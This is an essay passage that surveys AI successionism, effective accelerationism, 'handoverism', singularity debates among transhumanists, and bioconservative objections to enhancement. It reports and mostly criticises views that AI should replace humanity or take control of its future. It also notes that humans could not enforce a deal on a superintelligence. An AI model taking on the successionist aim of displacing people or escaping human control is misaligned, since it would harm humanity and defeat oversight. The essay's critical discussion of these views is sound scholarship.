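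Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would prefer it to decide the future. Samuel attended a symposium Faggella organised on the idea in New York in September 2025, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss that humans cannot imagine.

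Faggella sets two main tests for a worthy successor. It must be conscious, and it must keep developing new abilities and forms of life, a process he calls autopoiesis, or self-creation. He uses Spinoza's word "potentia" for the range of powers that help living things persist, and he wants that range to keep growing. An AI that failed these tests could end everything he values, so he has argued for international coordination rather than a race.

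These tests would be very hard to apply because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. They may also be too weak, since a conscious but miserable AI that filled the galaxy with ever more ingenious factories would seem to pass both. Faggella presumably wants the experiences to be good as well, but then the successor needs the right values, and someone has to decide what those are.

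### Effective accelerationism and d/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Samuel quotes him calling it a "meta-religion" and writing that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Unlike Faggella's view, e/acc includes no tests for a successor, because Verdon expects physics and markets to select the right future.

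The physics concerns systems that an outside source of energy drives, as sunlight drives life on Earth. For the microscopic changes in such a system, a standard result is

*P*(forward)/*P*(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *Q* is the heat that the change releases into its surroundings, *T* is their temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A change that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to undo itself. The physicist Jeremy England used results of this kind to suggest that matter may gradually settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and dissipating it, and that life may be one of them. Verdon extends the idea to civilisations:

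1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and put it to use.
2. Intelligence helps a civilisation to do this, and markets reward whoever does it best.
3. So the universe tends towards larger and more intelligent civilisations, whether or not they are biological.
4. Therefore people ought to help, by developing AI as fast as possible.

The equation does not establish the first step, because it compares how likely a change is with how likely its reversal is, and doesn't show which of all possible futures is most likely. England's broader suggestion is still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that it applies to economies.

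Even if the first three steps were true, the fourth would not follow, because a claim about what tends to happen cannot by itself show what people ought to do. Human bodies tend to age, but transhumanists do not conclude that people ought to speed up aging. Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025) describes a similar step in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He thinks e/acc belongs to a wider belief system whose adherents start from the idea that technology drives social change and add that such change is inherently progress. In e/acc, this becomes a moral duty to accelerate.

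A defender could supply the missing premise that using more energy is good in itself. But the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and nobody thinks it is 20 trillion times as valuable. The defender could answer that only energy put to intelligent use counts. This is more plausible, but it is a value judgement that would need defending even if nobody disputed the thermodynamics. Defenders can also argue on prudential grounds that groups that accelerate will outcompete those that do not, but this gives people a reason to join in only if they can expect to survive the competition.

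Markets are also a flawed guide, because a company that builds a dangerous AI would receive most of the profit if things went well but bear only a tiny part of the loss if everyone died. Market prices would therefore make the gamble look much better than it is.

Many people who put "e/acc" in their social-media profiles probably just wanted faster growth and less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he argued in his 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to human deaths. That is a reason to develop AI faster for people's benefit, and it does not support replacing them.

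Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc in his 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology usually does more harm than good, but he thinks superintelligent AI could be an exception because it might end humanity. He also thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters greatly. He would speed up those that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and cryptography.

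In an e/acc world, people would have to trust that the winners of the competition deserved to win, whereas Buterin wants to make it harder for any winner to dominate the rest. His defences may not hold against a superintelligence, which could respond to air filters that stop viruses by using other weapons. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that as a last resort governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, which brings d/acc closer to the plans for a pause.

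### Musk's bootloader

On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He had used the same image on 3 August 2014, the date given in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, and Altman later borrowed it. In 2014, Musk said he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it was increasingly probable they were.

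Several readers took the new post as an endorsement of replacement, and Torres reproduces some of their replies. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works for Musk's rival OpenAI, said Musk had claimed that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that Musk had recast his old warning but still worried about safety.

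Musk did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards, but he addressed the question in an interview released on 1 December, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but argued that humans should remain as a last safeguard because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His preferred future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs protect people and help them to flourish.

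Musk may have been repairing the damage by then, but he had also told a jury in April that indifference to human extinction was insane. In July, he had predicted in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. His statements suggest that he expects humans to lose control and hopes the machines will be kind. Whether this makes him a successionist depends on how the word is defined.

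### The quarrel over the word

Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term makes the wish to see humanity replaced look rarer than it is. Successionists in Samuel's sense would let newly built AIs displace humanity as an invasive species displaces the animals on an island. Many people who reject this, Torres says, still want posthumans to take over from the human species, but they want to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist".

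Samuel's reporting gives this some support, because the guests at Faggella's symposium included both transhumanists and successionists. A biologist there wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

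Torres acknowledges that a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace humans, and calls this the "coexistence view". But Torres thinks coexistence would fail in practice, because unaltered humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources. This is a serious worry, and Vinge had a version of it. But it is a forecast about what posthumans would do, and someone can be too optimistic about coexistence without wanting extinction. The extinction label is also awkward for a world in which every human freely chose to upload. The biological species would end, but nobody would have died if people can survive uploading.

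A newer term, "handoverism", covers people who would give up control but not their lives. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI that would then determine its future. Williams cites an estimate from Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports this. Teslo also describes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer such an outcome but could see no other, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Such people are resigned to losing control, unlike Faggella's guests, who applauded.

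### Whether better minds should replace us

The strongest reason to take succession seriously is that species membership seems a poor basis for moral worth. If an alien could suffer, hope and love as humans do, most people would think torturing it was wrong, even though it shared none of our genes. The same should apply to a machine with such a mind. So artificial successors could have moral worth, at least if machines can be conscious.

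A further claim is that machines could be better than humans. They might be happier, wiser and kinder, and a machine that never felt cruel or bored would have some advantages over us. But nothing guarantees that the machines that took over would be like this, and their ability to defeat humanity would be weak evidence that they were worthy successors. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, a post on LessWrong, points out that an AI might be able to destroy humanity yet lack the traits it would need to flourish afterwards, in which case progress would stop.

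Samuel raises a more basic doubt about ranking humans and machines. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to be judging from the point of view of the universe. It is a weaker argument that a future without humans would be worthless, because conscious machines would also be beings to whom things could have value.

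Even if the successors really would be better, it would not follow that humans should yield to them. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), David Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a non sequitur. A family does not gain a right to its neighbours' house by being kinder and happier. The conclusion needs something like the principle that people must always bring about the most value possible, however much this harms those already alive. Many philosophers reject that principle because it would also permit killing one person whenever this would allow two happier people to exist.

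Page's charge of speciesism does not fill the gap in the argument. If equal interests count equally whoever has them, a living person's interest in staying alive counts too, and killing people to make room for machines is as wrong as killing conscious machines to make room for people. In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams went further and argued that humans may reasonably favour their own kind. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left to ask anyone who agreed with them would be "Which side are you on?" Musk says he asked Page almost the same thing.

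How humanity ended would also matter. If people chose to have fewer and fewer children until no humans were left, as Moravec's comparison of humans to elderly parents might allow, nobody would have been killed. Many would still regret the loss of human languages, families and traditions, but they could not object on the same grounds as the victims of a massacre.

The case for succession depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious. An interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees in Faggella's series is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (*Martin Rees*). Nick Bostrom has described a possible future full of economic and technological marvels but with nobody there to enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. A machine that had learned from human writing could speak movingly about its inner life whether or not it had one, so humans might hand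 over the universe and never find out that they had extinguished Faggella's flame.

Coexistence would avoid most of that risk, and the machines would have to give up very little. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal in which current human values would govern the nearby region of space, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. On Bostrom's figures for the local supercluster, leaving the solar system to humans would mean the machines gave up one star in ten trillion. If the machines turned out not to be conscious, that one star would hold everything of value. Someone who strictly wanted to maximise value and was sure the machines were conscious might still want them to have the solar system too, but it is hard to see why anyone less certain would.

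Humans could not enforce such a deal against a superintelligence, however. It would hold only if the machines wanted to keep it, and the only known way to make that likely is to give them aims that include human welfare. Successionists who think it wrong to align AI with human values therefore cannot promise coexistence.

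## Technoprogressives and other transhumanists who doubt the singularity

Many supporters of human enhancement have doubted from the start that machines will overtake humanity in one decisive change, which successionists and people who want to make superintelligence safe both expect. Some of these doubters are economists or libertarians who think progress will come in uneven spurts. Others are technoprogressives, who worry that people waiting for a singularity will neglect the taxes, laws and health services that determine who benefits from new technology.

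### The extropians examine Vinge's idea

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that people had discussed the singularity thousands of times but had rarely examined it critically. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, including Max More, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the argument on the extropians' mailing list.

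Vinge was used to people who doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind. He noted that the critics he was answering more often rejected his claim that humans could not understand a world of superhuman minds. Some also doubted that the change would be sudden.

Hanson attacked the feedback loop in which intelligent machines make themselves more intelligent. Some people, he wrote, imagine a single engineer redesigning itself to be 1% more intelligent, and assume that this task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Adding some timings shows why that assumption matters. Suppose that the first improvement takes a week, and that each 1% gain in intelligence lets the engineer work 1% faster. What happens next depends on how difficult the later improvements are:

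- If they are all equally difficult, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and infinitely many fit into 101 weeks.
- If each is 1% more difficult than the last, each takes exactly a week. Intelligence doubles about every 70 weeks and never explodes.
- If each is 2% more difficult than the last, progress slows down. The first doubling takes almost two years and the second almost four.

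Hanson expected intelligence to become harder to improve, because people usually make the easy improvements first. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. Average IQ scores rose at a steady rate during the twentieth century. Computer tools made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips also became harder to design.

This evidence is about people, though, and buying more hardware does not add trained engineers. If an AI can do research, its owner can run many copies of it and apply an improvement in one to all of them. Research might then speed up even as each discovery became harder. Hanson's examples show that a runaway is not guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely.

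Hanson still expected growth to speed up eventually. In a paper from June 1998, which he summarises in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he argued that human impatience now limits economic growth, because people invest only if the return makes up for the wait. In a faster mode of growth, the only limit on investment would be the world's wealth. He thought historical trends suggested a switch to this mode in about 150 years, though a new technology might bring it sooner.

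Vinge compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot handle abstract ideas at all, whereas humans can and so might grasp the general nature of a much greater mind, especially if someone explained it to them. Bostrom added that if people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well. Vinge kept his intuition but admitted that he had come to find a "level-headed view of superhumanity" more plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition behind it.

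More objected to the predicted speed of the singularity. He was sure that someone would eventually build human-level AI. But human scientists had not yet worked out how to make a better mind, and he saw no reason why machines of similar intelligence should do so immediately. Even a superintelligence would need money, equipment and people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

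He therefore expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. In remarks reproduced in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he complained that the usual idea of a singularity assumes that all technologies take off together and at the same pace. He thought a series of surges was more likely, with each growing exponentially for a while and then leveling off.

More's argument is strongest if there are only a few superintelligences. He accepted that large numbers of them would speed up progress, and software is easy to copy. But physical delays would still slow the development of treatments for ageing, as Pinker's point about experiments also implies. A singularity in computing might therefore come well before the longer lives that most transhumanists wanted.

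Vinge also suggested how he might be wrong. The effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, a possibility he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Each doubling of computing power would add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in software. If engineers kept designing software to behave in fully predictable ways, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they began to use unpredictable, more biological methods for very powerful systems, he thought a singularity was probably coming. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that engineers train instead of writing line by line, so by this test the evidence favours Vinge's prediction.

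More debated the subject with Ray Kurzweil in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (February 2002). He said he had seen how limited people are in their wisdom, emotions, senses and bodies before he took an interest in accelerating technology. By then he thought a very fast change from human to posthuman was highly likely but not certain, a position closer to Vinge's than the one he had held four years earlier. In a passage quoted in Hughes's *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), More said the change would take hard work, wisdom and luck, and that history had made him "wary of all arguments to inevitability". Kurzweil, by contrast, argues that the exponential trends he describes continued through wars and depressions and that nothing is likely to stop them.

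Other transhumanists became more cautious after the dot-com crash of 2000. Their 1998 declaration had warned against "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ replaced that passage with a statement that "not all change is progress" and a call for urgent work on existential risks.

### Technoprogressive politics

James Hughes agreed with More that progress was not inevitable, but he drew the opposite political conclusion. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that people should be free to change their bodies and minds, and that democratic governments should make the means safe and available to everyone. He called this "democratic transhumanism", but the name "technoprogressivism" later replaced it.

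Dale Carrico, who teaches at Berkeley, gave an early definition of technoprogressivism. He argued that technological change can empower people when accountable, democratic authorities regulate it so that everyone affected gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits. In a 2005 essay that Hughes quotes, Carrico contrasted people who "profess to believe in progress" with those who work to achieve it. He thought that powerful people call progress a natural force partly to avoid admitting how much they owe to luck.

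Hughes thought the usual political map had no place for this combination of views. Twentieth-century politics was largely about economic questions, such as how much to tax and spend, and cultural ones, such as the rights of women and minorities. Hughes added biopolitics, which is about how far people may alter human biology and which beings should have rights. Treating economic and cultural politics as a single line from left to right gives four main positions:

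| | Supports radical enhancement | Opposes radical enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Technoprogressives, such as Hughes | Left bioconservatives, such as the activist Jeremy Rifkin |
| Right | Libertarian transhumanists, such as More | Right bioconservatives, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass |

The map explains some surprising alliances. Rifkin brought together secular and religious opponents of biotechnology, and Hughes shared organisations with libertarians who rejected most of his economic views. But the single line from left to right is too simple to place libertarians, who often side with the right on taxes and with the left on sex and drugs.

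Technoprogressives want public health systems to offer enhancements to everyone, so that the rich do not become healthier and more intelligent than other people. They also want governments to test enhancements for safety, whereas many extropians blamed regulation for slow medical progress. As automation spreads, technoprogressives want a basic income, a regular payment to every person whether or not they work. Hughes argued that automation could free people from labour, but that without collective action it might make them poor.

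They would also extend rights to all persons, human or not. Hughes defines a person as a self-aware being that has wishes about its own life, so great apes, posthumans and some future machines might count. He called the view that only humans can have such rights "human-racism".

In November 2014, after a conference in Paris, Hughes and other transhumanists issued the Technoprogressive Declaration. It calls for much more public research into ageing, universal access to the resulting treatments, and a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education for everyone. It urges supporters to work with movements for workers, disabled people, reproductive rights and drug-law reform. It also calls for faster approval of drugs and devices, which many libertarians want too.

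The declaration does not mention a singularity, and most of its demands would make sense without one. If AI never surpassed human intelligence, people would still have to decide who should pay for a drug that slowed ageing. But technoprogressives do expect machines to take over much human work. They differ from singularitarians mainly in not treating the result as settled.

Universal access would matter even more if progress became very fast. At Hanson's symposium, the researcher Anders Sandberg asked whether new technologies would spread as quickly as they improved, since people who get one early can use it to get the next one early. Suppose poor countries always receive a technology ten years after rich ones. If the technology doubles in power every five years, the rich countries' version is always four times as powerful. If it doubles every year, their version is about a thousand times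 as powerful. Vinge thought geography might matter less in future, and that something like a third world might be spread "city block by city block".

### Hughes on technological millennialism

Hughes objects to singularity thinking mainly because he believes it discourages people from taking part in politics. He argued this in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) about millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. Hughes finds this expectation in many religions and in secular movements.

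He begins with three Christian beliefs about how the perfect world will arrive. Premillennialists expect life to get much worse until God intervenes, and most think people can do nothing to change the timing. Amillennialists believe that an existing institution, such as the Church, is already bringing about the new world. Postmillennialists think that people must first achieve certain things, such as a just society.

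Hughes sees the same pattern among Marxists. Some waited for capitalism to destroy itself. Some foreign admirers of Stalin or Mao thought paradise had already begun in the Soviet Union or China. Leninists thought history was on their side but that a revolutionary party had to act. Hughes also describes messianic movements, whose members believe that one leader or group will bring about the new world.

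He then names four biases that can distort judgements about the future. Utopian optimists are too sure things will go well, and apocalyptic pessimists are too sure they will go badly. Fatalists think nothing people do will change the outcome. Messianists think everything depends on a particular person, group or project.

A person can have more than one of these biases. In 2010 Hughes described Kurzweil's version of the singularity as both over-optimistic and fatalistic. He put Hugo de Garis, who was certain that AI would eventually cause mass death, among the fatalistic pessimists. He thought some followers of the Singularity Institute were messianic because they believed particular work on friendly AI would prevent an apocalypse and guarantee a utopia.

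Hughes gives examples of how such biases affect decisions about risk. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for the world to give up some research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, because their products might copy themselves out of control. Kurzweil was far more hopeful, but he and Joy agreed about how fast these technologies were coming, and both distrusted government regulation. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they feared would help terrorists. By the next year, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against that strain. The case shows that people who think only about the worst use of a discovery can miss its value for defence. It does not prove that publishing the genome was wise, because the same information might still help someone make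 a weapon.

Hughes also thinks that apocalyptic fears after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the US government to spend too much on bioterrorism and too little on natural pandemics, which were more likely and could kill more people. Covid-19 later gave this view considerable support.

Fear of catastrophe can also be useful. In the late 1990s engineers warned that old software, which stored only the last two digits of each year, might mistake 2000 for 1900 and cause failures in power plants and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and little went wrong. Analysts still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. Hughes regards the episode as a success because people turned their anxiety into practical work through existing institutions.

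He thinks millennialists more often dismiss politics. People who believe the outcome is fixed have little reason to vote or campaign, and those who believe a small group must save the world may care more about that group's mission than about winning public support for a policy. If democratic government seems too slow, they may welcome an authoritarian leader who promises quick action. They may also see their critics as enemies of humanity's future.

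In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), James Hughes argued that a violent confrontation was becoming more likely because all sides believed the fate of humanity was at stake. He thought transhumanists and singularitarians were more likely to be attacked than to attack others. Anarchist opponents of nanotechnology had already named the Singularity Institute and Peter Thiel among their targets.

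The singularitarians' forecasts could still be right, because a prediction can resemble a religious prophecy and come true. Hughes accepts this, and gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case in which apocalyptic fear was entirely reasonable. His list of biases can help identify arguments that need another look, but each forecast has to be judged on the evidence about AI.

Hughes's account also fits the Singularity Institute's later history poorly. The institute, now called MIRI, wants a treaty against superintelligence, the kind of state action he accused millennialists of neglecting. Its researchers turned to governments as they became more pessimistic. Strong apocalyptic beliefs can therefore lead people into politics, as Hughes's own example of the year 2000 suggests.

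In a 2009 essay published by the IEET, Émile Torres, now a critic of transhumanism, argued that technology was making humanity better at destroying itself, that believers in progress ignored contrary evidence, and that premodern people might have been at least as happy as modern ones. Torres still supported transhumanism, partly because trying to give up technological development seemed more dangerous. Hughes welcomed the criticism but thought such resigned support would not inspire anyone. He wanted to keep the hope of a much better future without promising that it would come.

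### Carrico against democratic transhumanism

Carrico came to believe that even this hope did harm. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he argued that nobody can sensibly be for or against "technology", because there are only particular technologies that help some people and harm others. He made a similar point about "enhancement". Teaching that raises exam scores may leave pupils less critical, so whether it enhances them depends on what they and others value. People who call a change an enhancement without saying whom it helps and what is lost hide a political choice.

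Carrico calls transhumanism a "superlative" form of futurism, because he thinks transhumanists inflate ordinary policy questions into promises of transcendence:

- They turn questions about secure networks and usable software into the hope of superintelligence.
- They turn questions about medical research and access to health care into the hope of vastly enhanced bodies and near-immortality.
- They turn questions about poverty and welfare into the hope that technology will make everything abundant.

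Carrico argues that in each case the promise draws attention away from something governments could do now. Someone who expects nanotechnology to end scarcity may see little point in arguing about taxes. Hughes had made almost the same complaint about singularitarians, but Carrico applied it to Hughes as well.

Carrico and Hughes agreed on a good deal of policy. Carrico supported a basic income and had defended the idea beside Hughes at a conference in 2005. But he objected when Hughes presented it as part of transhumanism, because he thought very few transhumanists wanted it. He also thought Hughes was wrong to describe singularitarians as a subculture, since most transhumanists took some version of the singularity seriously. In his view, people on the left could campaign for fair access to medicine without joining transhumanists, and joining them helped libertarians whose politics the left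 opposed.

The movement's own surveys partly support each of them. Members who called themselves technoprogressive were a minority of respondents, but so were those who expected a sudden, worldwide upheaval by 2040.

Hughes replied to such criticism that technoprogressives were continuing the work of Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet, who had hoped to defeat disease and death as well as oppression. He also argued that transhumanists had become less hostile to government as they studied catastrophic risks and how to regulate them. In his 2008 chapter, he added that movements for social change did best when they pursued practical goals through human effort, but that the hope of a utopia helped people take risks together. If so, the promise of much longer lives might win support for public medicine that an ordinary health budget would not win.

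Carrico's argument that talk of superintelligence distracts people from more urgent problems depends heavily on what technology can do, because ignoring superintelligence would be a mistake if it is possible soon. In 2013 Carrico wrote that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses. That comparison now looks weak, since enormous amounts of cheap computation have helped to produce AI systems that solve famous open problems in mathematics. His question about who benefits still matters, because discovering a treatment for ageing with AI would not settle who receives it.

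### Whether democratic politics can keep up

Technoprogressives need change to be slow enough for voters and officials to respond. If More is right about surges, governments will have time to correct mistakes between them. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be "ever so much safer". He imagined two countries racing to build military superintelligence, spying on each other and taking ever greater risks in the final hours. Elections and new taxes would be too slow to influence events on that timescale.

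Even a less extreme change would strain ordinary politics. If an economy doubled every year, as under Plan A, it would grow to 16 times its size during a four-year term, and voters would be judging a government by promises it made under very different conditions.

Some policies would adjust automatically as output grew. If annual output is worth $90,000 per person and the government pays out a fifth of it equally, everyone receives $18,000 a year. If output doubles, the payment rises to $36,000 without a new law. The government could not raise the money mainly from taxes on wages, because wages might shrink as machines took over the work. It would have to tax profits, land or the ownership of machines, and the owners would have the money and the motive to resist. The government would therefore find it easier to introduce such taxes before most people lost their jobs than afterwards.

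Safety regulation would adjust less easily. If inspectors needed a year to test an AI system and companies released a better one every three months, the inspectors would always be four generations behind. Governments could avoid this by banning each system until it passed, which would slow releases to the pace of testing. But if only one country did this, the work might move abroad. To control very fast AI progress, technoprogressives would therefore need international agreements much like those in Plan A.

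Granting rights to all persons, as technoprogressives promise, would also complicate elections. If a conscious program could vote and copy itself a million times, it might gain a million votes, and whoever owned the most computers could win. A government could forbid such copying, but that would restrict morphological freedom. It could instead give all the copies one vote between them, which would treat some persons as less than equal citizens. Hughes argues that machines could be persons, but his argument does not establish which policy would be fairer.

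Democracies can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, within weeks of the first Covid-19 lockdowns, the US Congress approved about $2 trillion in emergency spending. But Congress acted after the danger was visible, and it could correct some of its mistakes later. If the first clear sign of a dangerous superintelligence were that people could no longer control it, even a quick response would come too late.

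Singularitarians face this problem too, because MIRI's treaty and Plan A both depend on governments. Anyone who thinks governments are too slow to regulate AI must also doubt those plans. Technoprogressives can reasonably reply that the possibility of a fast singularity makes politics more urgent now, since taxes, inspectors and treaties would have to be in place before anyone was sure they were needed. Governments and companies managed to prepare in time for the year 2000 computer bug, but they knew exactly when the danger would come and how to repair the software.

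## The case for remaining human

Technoprogressives want everyone to have access to safe enhancements. Other writers, most of them bioconservatives, think a posthuman future would be a mistake even if everyone had that access, because people would lose something valuable by getting exactly what transhumanists promise. Their arguments don't depend on one another.

### Equality

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. He thought that people who differ in intelligence, strength and character still share an essential human quality that entitles them all to the same basic respect. He called this quality "Factor X" and described it as a combination of reason, language and feeling that could not be reduced to any one of them. If some people changed that combination in themselves or their children, they might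 claim more rights than people who had not. He also thought that good and bad traits were too entangled to separate safely, so that people who could never feel jealous, for example, might not be able to love.

Bostrom replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that "dignity" can mean either a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect or excellence of character, and he thinks posthumans could have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two hostile species, because he expects a continuum of people with different modifications. He points out that the tallest 90% of people could already band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they do not.

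That comparison is reassuring about modest enhancements but less so about radical ones, because laws restrain tall people only as long as no group of them can outwit or overpower the police. Bostrom accepts that a being able to take over the planet would be a different matter, and that anyone who created one would have to ensure it had humane inclinations. The safety of unenhanced people would then depend on something like alignment, whether the new beings were machines or altered humans.

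The philosopher Nicholas Agar has raised the possibility that posthumans would deserve a higher moral status than humans. Most people think it can be right to sacrifice a mouse for a human, and posthumans might reason the same way about humans. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act and be held responsible for their actions has full status, and greater intelligence doesn't raise it, just as a professor has no stronger right to life than a bus driver. This view fits how people treat differences in intelligence today, but it would protect humans only if posthumans accepted it too.

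### Designed children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people need to see their lives as their own to shape, and that parents who design their children could undermine this. A daughter can question her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she cannot do the same with genes her parents chose before she was born. She might feel that she was partly their product and no longer quite their equal. Habermas made an exception for preventing grave diseases, because parents can reasonably presume that the future child would agree.

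Bostrom answers that a child has no more choice over her genes when they are left to chance. Better health or self-control might even give her more ways to live. He recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). He also imagines that playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical. He argues that nobody would ban this for fear that a violinist might one day learn that her parents had "programmed" her, and he calls it "doublethink" to use that fear against genetic enhancement.

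Habermas could reply that chance is not a person, so nobody can feel subordinate to it. But parents already make irreversible choices for children too young to object, such as which language they hear first. His argument works best against parents who select traits to suit a particular ambition. A better memory would be useful in almost any life, whereas a body built for gymnastics would suit only a few. The argument does not apply to adults who enhance themselves, and they might become posthuman without anyone designing a child.

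### Giftedness

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, agreed with Bostrom that no child chooses her own genes, but in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he objected to the attitude of parents who design their children. Good parents, he thought, accept their children as gifts and are "open to the unbidden", a phrase he borrowed from the theologian William F. May. He argued that parents who design a child are trying to master something they should learn to welcome, even if the child comes to no harm.

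Sandel thought that this attitude would damage society as well as families. He argued that successful people owe something to others partly because their talents are a matter of luck. If parents routinely chose their children's talents, the successful would find it easier to believe they owed nothing, and people might blame the parents of a disabled child for not preventing the disability. He compared this to insurance. If 100 people each have a 1% risk of an illness that costs $100,000 to treat, each has good reason to pay $1,000 into a common fund. But if a test shows which one will fall ill, the other 99 no longer have a selfish reason to pay.

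Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, also called human nature a "special gift". Bostrom replied that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and listed cancer, malaria, dementia, and the human tendencies to murder and racism. Sandel could accept much of this, because he thought that curing a sick child respects her natural abilities. But he then needs a way to tell gifts from illnesses, and natural origin cannot be the test, since nature supplies both. The philosopher Frances Kamm added that parents can want a child to have a better memory for the child's own sake, without craving mastery.

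Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2006 that much opposition to enhancement is status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because it is familiar. Under their "reversal test", anyone who thinks greater intelligence would be bad must say whether lower intelligence would be better, and anyone who thinks both would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be about right. This is a fair challenge to predictions that enhancement would have bad results. It also applies to lifespan, since few people who lived to 300 would choose to die at 80. But it does not answer Sandel, who can object to parents choosing a child's intelligence without taking a view on which level is best.

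### Repugnance

Kass made his best-known argument in "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), a few months after Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people have calmly accepted some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a deep wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. Most people are sure that incest between a father and his adult daughter is wrong, even if both consent, and would not change their minds if they lost a debate about it. Kass thought human cloning was a similar case.

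But many people once felt the same disgust at marriages between people of different races. Kass also opposed IVF in the 1970s, and it has since led to more than ten million births. Revulsion may be a good reason to think harder about a technology, but we need an argument to tell whether that revulsion reflects wisdom or prejudice.

Kass also argued, without relying on disgust, that people who completely mastered their own nature would become feeble and shallow, each a "contented cow", like the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that the people in the novel are not posthumans. Their rulers deliberately stunt their minds and condition them not to want independence, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

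Bostrom is right about the novel, but Kass's fear does not require a tyrant. Bostrom's posthumans would be able to control their own emotions. Someone who used that power to remove every desire except the desire for comfort would no longer want to change back. Bostrom accepts that some people might choose a degraded life, and would rely on education and persuasion to discourage it. These may work before the change, but probably not afterwards. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that he pictured a dignified posthuman world without addressing warnings against just such a world by Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher of dignity.

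### What humans rightly value

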